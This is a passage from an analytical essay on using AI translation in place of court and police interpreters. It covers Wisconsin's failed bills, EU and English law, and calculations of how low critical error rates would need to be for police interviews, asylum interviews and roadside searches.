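### Wisconsin's attempt to replace interpreters

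The most direct attempt to allow AI interpreting in court was the Wisconsin Legislature's *2025 Assembly Bill 292* (2025), which would have let judges use AI "in lieu of or in addition to" an interpreter in any civil or criminal proceeding. A court could have replaced the interpreter without the defendant waiving the right to one. A second bill, AB 377, would have granted a similar power and made English the state's official language.

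The sponsors of AB 377 cited the cost and shortage of court interpreters. Wisconsin had 135 certified court interpreters, only 64 of them in languages other than Spanish, and some judges had to postpone cases while they looked for an interpreter. Courts billed for more than 26,200 hours of interpreting in 2023, up 27% in five years, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Wisconsin bill would allow court interpreters to work remotely during trials*. GovTech's *Bill Would Allow AI-Assisted Translation in Wis. Courtrooms* reported that Dane County's annual interpreting costs had risen from about $171,000 to $408,000 in ten years. Representative David Murphy, the lead sponsor, said courts sometimes had to fly interpreters in from other states (Slator's *Wisconsin Bill Proposes English as State Language, and Allows AI Court Interpreting*).

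They also argued that the power was optional, so counties could keep their interpreters. Senator Chris Kapenga saw AB 292 as a first step towards a pilot in which courts would try different products and "get comfort levels" with them. He expected judges to protect anyone whose rights were at risk. Representative Dave Maxey agreed that translation had to be accurate even for a speeding ticket, and thought speakers could check it by reading their words on the screen.

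The shortage is real, and a postponed hearing can keep someone in jail. But Maxey's check would catch only misheard words, not mistranslated ones. Comfort is also a poor measure, because people's confidence had little to do with quality in the experiments. The possible saving is modest, since county courts spent about $3.7 million on interpreters in 2023, roughly $22 for each of the 167,000 residents with limited English.

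Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, told GovTech that AI was clearly better than having no translator, but he worried about using it to replace existing translators. Annette Zimmermann, a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, did not think a county's freedom to opt out was a meaningful safeguard. That freedom does not give defendants a choice. The ACLU of Wisconsin (2026) added that the state's supreme court had recognised a constitutional right to have a criminal trial translated, which a statute could not remove. Its advocacy director asked whether the developer, the vendor, the court or the state would be responsible for an error that affected a trial, which the bill did not address.

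Legislators amended AB 377 in response to such objections. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Legal Groups Warn AI Court Interpreters Could Jeopardize Rights* (2026), the amendment ruled out AI interpreting for people accused of violent crimes, but the ACLU of Wisconsin thought it might instead remove those defendants' right to a qualified interpreter.

The Wisconsin Assembly passed AB 377 by 51 votes to 45 on 15 January 2026, and a Senate committee backed it by 3 to 2 in March. The bill died on 23 March without a vote in the full Senate (LegiScan's *WI AB377*). AB 292 (LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025)) and its Senate companion, SB 295 (Wisconsin Legislature's *Senate Bill 295* (2025)), failed the same day. Wisconsin courts therefore did not gain the power to replace interpreters with AI.

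In 2025, Ohio's Supreme Court considered a rule that would have let generative AI assist with translation, except in "substantive" proceedings (Slator's *Proposed Wisconsin Bill Could See Courts Introduce AI Interpreting and Translation*).

### European Union law

Directive 2010/64/EU gives criminal suspects the right to an interpreter during police questioning and in court, and to written translations of essential documents such as the charge and the judgment. Interpreting and translation must be "of a quality sufficient to safeguard the fairness of the proceedings", in particular so that suspects know the case against them and can defend themselves. Suspects also have the right to complain that the quality is too low.

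The directive dates from 2010 and does not mention machine translation. It allows interpreters to work by telephone or video and expects states to work towards a register of qualified people, so its drafters plainly had humans in mind. A government could still argue that good enough software meets the quality test. It would need a way to prove that quality, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a 2021 case from Hungary that national courts must be able to review the quality of interpreting. When an authority other than a criminal court punishes a minor offence, as with many traffic violations, the directive applies only if the case goes to such a court on appeal, so many roadside conversations fall outside it.

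The asylum procedure regulation sets a looser test. The interpreter at the personal interview must be able to ensure "appropriate communication" between the applicant and the official.

The EU's AI Act puts stricter duties on "high-risk" systems, which it lists by purpose. The list includes systems that help officials examine asylum claims, help police assess the reliability of evidence, or help judges interpret facts and law, but it does not include translation. The Act also exempts systems that only do preparatory work, and its preamble gives the translation of initial documents as an example.

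An ordinary document translator is therefore probably not high-risk. The classification of live interpreting in an asylum interview is less clear, because the official receives the evidence through the translation, which makes it more than preparatory work. A tool that also flagged contradictions in the applicant's story would be much easier to classify as high-risk. Classification depends largely on the developer's intended purpose, so a public app on an officer's phone could escape the stricter duties even when the officer uses it for something serious.

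The Act originally applied those duties to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest.

### Police and courts in England and Wales

PACE Code C makes chief officers responsible for providing appropriately qualified, independent interpreters for suspects who need them. It also adopted the EU directive's test of fairness, which still applies now that Britain has left the EU. A detective who interviewed a suspect through an app would have trouble showing that the app met the requirement for an appropriately qualified interpreter.

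The rules for street stops are much looser. Under PACE Code A, which covers stop and search, an officer who doubts that a person understands English must take reasonable steps to explain the person's rights. If the person has a companion, the officer must try to find out whether the companion can interpret. A translation app could well count as a reasonable step, and might do better than a young relative who is embarrassed to interpret.

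In the criminal courts, staff must arrange interpreting at every hearing for a defendant who needs it. The interpreter normally swears or affirms that they will interpret faithfully, which software cannot do. For asylum interviews, the Immigration Rules require an interpreter who can ensure "appropriate communication", a phrase also used in EU law.

### Whether any rule sets an accuracy level

None of these laws or guides states a minimum accuracy for a translation. They rely on a person's qualifications, a review, or a general description of the result.

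| Rule or guidance | Whom it binds | Position on machine translation | Test of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 C.F.R. Part 92 | Federally funded health providers | Human review for critical text | A qualified translator has reviewed it |
| Guide by Spulak | Nobody (advice to state courts) | Never in court; simple matters elsewhere | Regular checks, no pass mark |
| Attorney General's 2025 memo | Federal agencies, as encouragement | Agency's discretion | "Responsible use", undefined |
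| Wisconsin's AB 292 (failed) | Would have covered state courts | Judge's discretion | None |
| Directive 2010/64/EU | EU states bound by it | Not mentioned | Enough to keep proceedings fair |
| PACE Code C | Police in England and Wales | Assumes a qualified interpreter | Enough to keep proceedings fair |
| EU AI Act | Developers and users of high-risk systems | Allowed | Developer declares the accuracy; no minimum |

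The AI Act comes closest to setting a numerical accuracy standard, because it requires developers of high-risk systems to state how accurate their product is and how they measured it. An asylum office could use these figures to compare products, but the Act sets no minimum score.

Spulak warns that even a 6% error rate can be dangerous when the information is critical, but does not name a safe rate. Runyon reports in *AI in court translation* that Orange County's court had certified reviewers grade its translations, and they found major errors in 3% of the Spanish ones and 4% of the Vietnamese ones. The American rules do not determine whether 3% is acceptable, although human court interpreters have to reach a fixed pass mark.

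Requiring human review avoids the need for a numerical standard, but it works only for documents. A translator can correct a notice before the court sends it out, but in a conversation such as a traffic stop, the driver answers the question before anyone can review the translation.

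## How reliable the software would need to be

Orange County's Spanish translations had a 3% rate of major errors. Whether such a rate is good enough depends on how many statements in an encounter matter, how many errors somebody catches, and what happens to the person when an error is missed. Nobody seems to have measured the rate of undetected critical errors in real police, asylum or court conversations, so the inputs to the calculations here are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

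### Pass marks for written translations

The translation industry already sets pass marks for documents. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a buyer of legal translations who requires a score of 99.5 out of 100, which allows five penalty points per 1,000 words. A buyer of technical help written by users might accept 97.2, which allows 28.

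The usual penalty for a critical error is 25 points. At that penalty, a legal text whose only error is critical passes if it has at least 5,000 words, and a help page passes if it has at least 1,000. *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025) sets the penalty at 100 points and lets evaluators choose the pass mark. With a pass mark of 99.5, the legal text would need at least 20,000 words to pass.

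*Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) tested LLM translations of the ancient physician Galen's Greek. For one of his works, 29 of 30 translations passed on their overall score, but only 26 passed when any critical error meant failure, a rule many evaluators use.

### From one statement to a whole conversation

A conversation can fail in the same way, at any of the statements that matter. Suppose an encounter has *n* consequential statements, and each has a probability *p* of containing a critical error that nobody detects. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

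1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The table shows this chance for four invented encounters. The last column gives the highest *p* that would keep it to 5%.

| Encounter | *n* | *p* = 1% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 0.05% | Highest *p* for a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request to search a car | 3 | 3% | 0.3% | 0.15% | 1.7% |
| Visit to a court counter | 20 | 18% | 2% | 1% | 0.26% |
| Police interview | 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 4.9% | 0.05% |
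| Long asylum interview | 300 | 95% | 26% | 14% | 0.02% |

Software that gets 99% of consequential statements right would therefore make a critical error in almost two-thirds of the police interviews. To make such an error in only 5% of interviews, it would need to get no more than about one consequential statement in 2,000 wrong.

The target is easier to reach if people catch some of the software's errors. If they catch and correct a share *d* of the critical errors, the undetected rate falls from *p* to *p*(1 − *d*). In the experiment with Covid-19 sentences, people without any aid rejected about half of the bad translations. At that rate, the software in the police interview could make critical errors in 0.1% of statements, instead of 0.05%, and still meet the target. If people caught nine errors in ten, it could make them in 0.5%.

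But *d* is unlikely to stay the same as engines improve. Garland and Berger (2026), in *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems*, tested how well quality estimation software separates faulty passages from correct ones. One program, CometKiwi, had a 79% chance of ranking a random faulty passage below a random correct one when the translations came from the weakest of three Chinese-to-English systems, but only a 66% chance when they came from the best. Guessing would give 50%. The translations date from 2023, and the test counted even minor errors. People may also find a better system's errors harder to detect. If a new engine cuts the error rate from 1% to 0.5% but detection falls from 60% to 40%, undetected errors drop only from 0.4% to 0.3%.

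The formula also treats errors as independent, but Lommel and colleagues point out that in real texts they are neither independent nor evenly spread. Suppose one police interview in ten involves a dialect that the software handles badly, with critical errors in 10% of statements, and the other nine have none. The average error rate is still 1%, but only about 10% of interviews contain a critical error, instead of 63%. An agency that looked only at the average would miss that almost every interview in that dialect contains critical errors, typically about ten.

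Errors may also cluster in the statements that matter most, since these tend to contain the legal terms. Suppose a tenth of all statements are consequential. If the software gets 99% of all statements right but all its errors are in consequential ones, *p* is 10%.

### What it would take to prove it

A clean test does not show that the error rate is zero. Testers who find no critical errors in *N* independent statements can ask how high the true rate could be before such a result became unlikely. At the usual 95% confidence level, the limit is the rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)ᴺ = 0.05. For small *p*, this gives approximately

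*p* = 3/*N*.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule to surgeons who report operations without complications. For translation, it means that 100 perfectly translated statements are still compatible with an error rate of up to 3%. At that rate, 95% of the police interviews would contain a critical error. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% takes about 6,000 statements without a critical error.

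Even good software could fail that test. A system with a true error rate of 0.01%, one-fifth of the maximum allowed, would have about a 45% chance of making at least one error in 6,000 statements. Testers could allow one error, but they would then need about 9,500 statements to support the same conclusion.

Each test covers one language, one direction of translation and one kind of encounter. If a qualified translator needs a minute per statement, 6,000 statements take 100 hours, which a state could easily afford for Spanish. For a body camera that translates 50 languages in both directions, testing would take 600,000 statements and 10,000 hours. Some of those languages have very few qualified translators, and the tests would have to be repeated for each new translation engine.

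The statements also have to be varied. An engine that translates a sentence correctly once will probably do so again, so 6,000 repetitions of the same rights warning would show very little about how it translates other sentences. If errors cluster by speaker, 6,000 statements from 60 people also give much less information than the rule assumes.

Testers can account for errors that cluster within a conversation by counting whole conversations. If 60 randomly chosen interviews contain no critical errors, the rule gives an upper limit of 3/60, or 5%, for the share of faulty interviews. With 100 consequential statements in each interview, testers must still check 6,000 statements, but the result no longer depends on errors being independent within an interview. The 60 people interviewed must still be representative of those the police question.

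Ordinary quality checks are far too small to establish how reliable the software is. Gladkoff, Sorokina and colleagues (2022) calculated in *Measuring Uncertainty in Translation Quality Evaluation (TQE)* that measuring an error rate of 7% to within two percentage points takes 625 sentences, or about 42 pages. A one-page sample would leave the rate anywhere between zero and 19%. The researchers assumed that errors were evenly spread and warned that if errors cluster, an evaluator may need a much larger sample or may have to check everything.

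### Four possible standards

An agency could set an absolute ceiling, refusing to use software that makes critical errors in more than, say, 0.05% of consequential statements. A suspect's protection would then not depend on the local budget or on how hard interpreters are to find. However, certified interpreters might not meet the ceiling either, and an agency that applied it to them too could end up with nobody to interpret. Deciding which errors are critical is also a problem. Lommel and colleagues report that trained linguists often disagree about individual sentences, so the result of a test that allows no errors could depend on one disputed word.

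Software that makes errors as often as a certified interpreter doesn't necessarily pose the same risk, because its errors can affect more cases. An interpreter who misunderstands a word affects only their own cases, but if an engine mistranslates "search", every officer who uses it may ask drivers the wrong question. It may therefore be reasonable to demand more of software than of the interpreters it replaces, even though courts already accept that interpreters make mistakes.

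It is also hard to prove that an app is as reliable as an interpreter. If interpreters made critical errors in 0.5% of statements and an app made them in 1%, testers would need about 3,700 statements from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to use the same measure for both. Suppose an app makes no errors in 1,000 statements and an interpreter makes two. The rule of three gives the app's error rate an upper limit of 0.3%, which looks worse than the interpreter's observed 0.2%, even though the app made fewer errors. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing methods in this way.

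One possible standard is that the software must be better than the help actually available. This suits people who want the conversation and would otherwise get no help, such as a visitor who needs a restraining order. But an agency can also meet the standard by cutting its interpreting budget, which is easier than improving the app. A court that adopted this standard would need to show what help it had tried to find, and would probably need a separate minimum for accuracy.

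If a person reviews every output, the agency does not have to choose an acceptable error rate. Reviewers miss errors too, but one who caught 90% of critical errors would reduce a rate of 0.5% to 0.05%, the rate in the police interview example. In a live conversation, though, having a person check each sentence before the other side hears it has little advantage over having that person interpret.

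For documents, the main objection to human review is cost, and agencies may be tempted to review only the passages that software flags as doubtful. Garland and Berger explain how to choose the cut-off score from a sample that people have already checked. In their example, six of ten passages contain errors. Reviewers must read the eight with the worst scores if the buyer will tolerate one faulty passage, and all ten if the buyer will tolerate none. The method also assumes that reviewers correct every error they see. A court order of ten passages would be quicker to review in full.

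None of these standards suits every encounter. Parity seems the right minimum where software would replace a legally guaranteed interpreter. Comparison with the available help makes sense for a voluntary visit to a court counter, if the visitor can come back and correct a mistake. Full review is feasible for documents that people rely on, and I see no good reason for a court to accept less.

### A medical emergency and a request to search

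Suppose a state trooper stops a car and finds the driver struggling to breathe. The trooper's translation app makes a critical error in 2% of statements, and reaching a telephone interpreter will take 15 minutes.

The trooper needs to ask about allergies, medicines and what happened, which takes about five consequential statements. The chance of at least one critical error is 9.6%. If half of such errors lead to serious harm, using the app carries about a 5% risk of serious harm. If waiting 15 minutes would cause serious harm in 30% of these emergencies, the app is clearly better, and would remain so until it made critical errors in about 17% of statements.

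That is a very low standard, but some software might still fail to meet it. In the Seattle hospital test, 92% of the short Somali sections contained a serious error. The trooper should also call the interpreter while using the app, because the emergency justifies using it only for questions that can't wait. An instruction about next week's medicine, for example, can wait for the interpreter. Deng and colleagues cite an earlier test in which Google Translate turned an instruction to "hold" a kidney medicine into Chinese for "keep taking" it.

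Now suppose the driver is well and the trooper wants to search the car but has no legal ground except the driver's consent. Three statements are consequential: the request, the explanation that the driver may refuse, and the answer. With the same app, the chance of a critical error is 5.9%, lower than in the emergency. About 590 of 10,000 such requests would contain one.

Waiting does the driver no medical harm, though the police may lose evidence, which would harm the public. A wrongful search also can't be undone, even if a judge later excludes what the police found.

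Better software would reduce the number of faulty requests, but the app would still not be the best choice. At an error rate of 0.05% per statement, about 15 of the 10,000 requests would contain a critical error. A professionally translated card with "yes" and "no" boxes would avoid nearly all of these errors, at least for drivers who can read it. An accuracy of 98% is therefore good enough for the emergency but not for the search, even though the emergency involves more statements and a greater chance of error.

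### Published risk tiers

Several organisations have proposed sorting uses of AI by risk. One example is Spulak's short list of court conversations suitable for an app. The organisations say much less about acceptable error rates. The Council on Criminal Justice's *AI User Decision Framework* (2026), which covers AI in criminal justice generally, recommends independent testing, particularly for "substantial-risk" systems whose errors could lead to wrongful detention. A police interview app seems to belong in that group. Independent testing would stop a department from relying on the vendor's claims, but the department would still have to decide what error rate to accept.

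The SAFE AI Task Force (2025) and a coalition concerned with sign language have published interpreting checklists on when to use AI, when to combine it with a person and when to keep a qualified interpreter. In its guidelines for courts, the Council of Europe asks for reliable communication, fairness, transparency and safeguards. A court would have to define "reliable" in terms it could measure.

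An article in FedScoop advises government agencies to test several systems against human translators for each use, and suggests sending low-confidence translations to a person. It says that different uses may need different cut-off scores. Lommel and colleagues give a pass mark of 99.5, but it is an example for written text and counts errors of style. Nobody seems to have published a maximum rate of critical errors for spoken translation in police, asylum or court encounters.

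### Safeguards that make a higher error rate tolerable

Professional translations of fixed text reduce the number of statements that depend on the software. If 30 of the 100 consequential statements in a police interview are standard warnings and explanations, replacing them with translated forms or recordings raises the tolerable error rate from 0.05% to about 0.07%. This probably understates the benefit, because the formula counts every consequential statement equally and those 30 probably include the ones that matter most, such as the explanation of the right to a lawyer.

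A right to switch to a human interpreter helps only if someone notices a problem, and fluent mistranslations are easy to miss. Departments could guard against them by making the switch automatic when a conversation reaches certain subjects, such as consent or a plea.

Later review can make a much larger difference if it happens before the decision. Suppose software makes critical errors in 0.5% of the statements in an asylum interview, the people present catch half, and a translator who checks the recording catches 80% of the rest. The remaining rate is

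0.5% × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05%.

The software could therefore make ten times as many errors as would be acceptable without any checks. Asylum offices often take months to decide a claim, so they have time for such checks. In a roadside search, the same checks would come too late to protect the driver, though they could still show a court what the driver had heard.

This kind of review requires the original audio as well as the software's transcript and translation. The recordings would also give agencies the test material they lack. A police department that stored its machine-translated conversations for a year could pay translators to check 60 of them, chosen at random from those in the language it most often needs translated. This would test the software on the accents, background noise and questions that its officers encounter.
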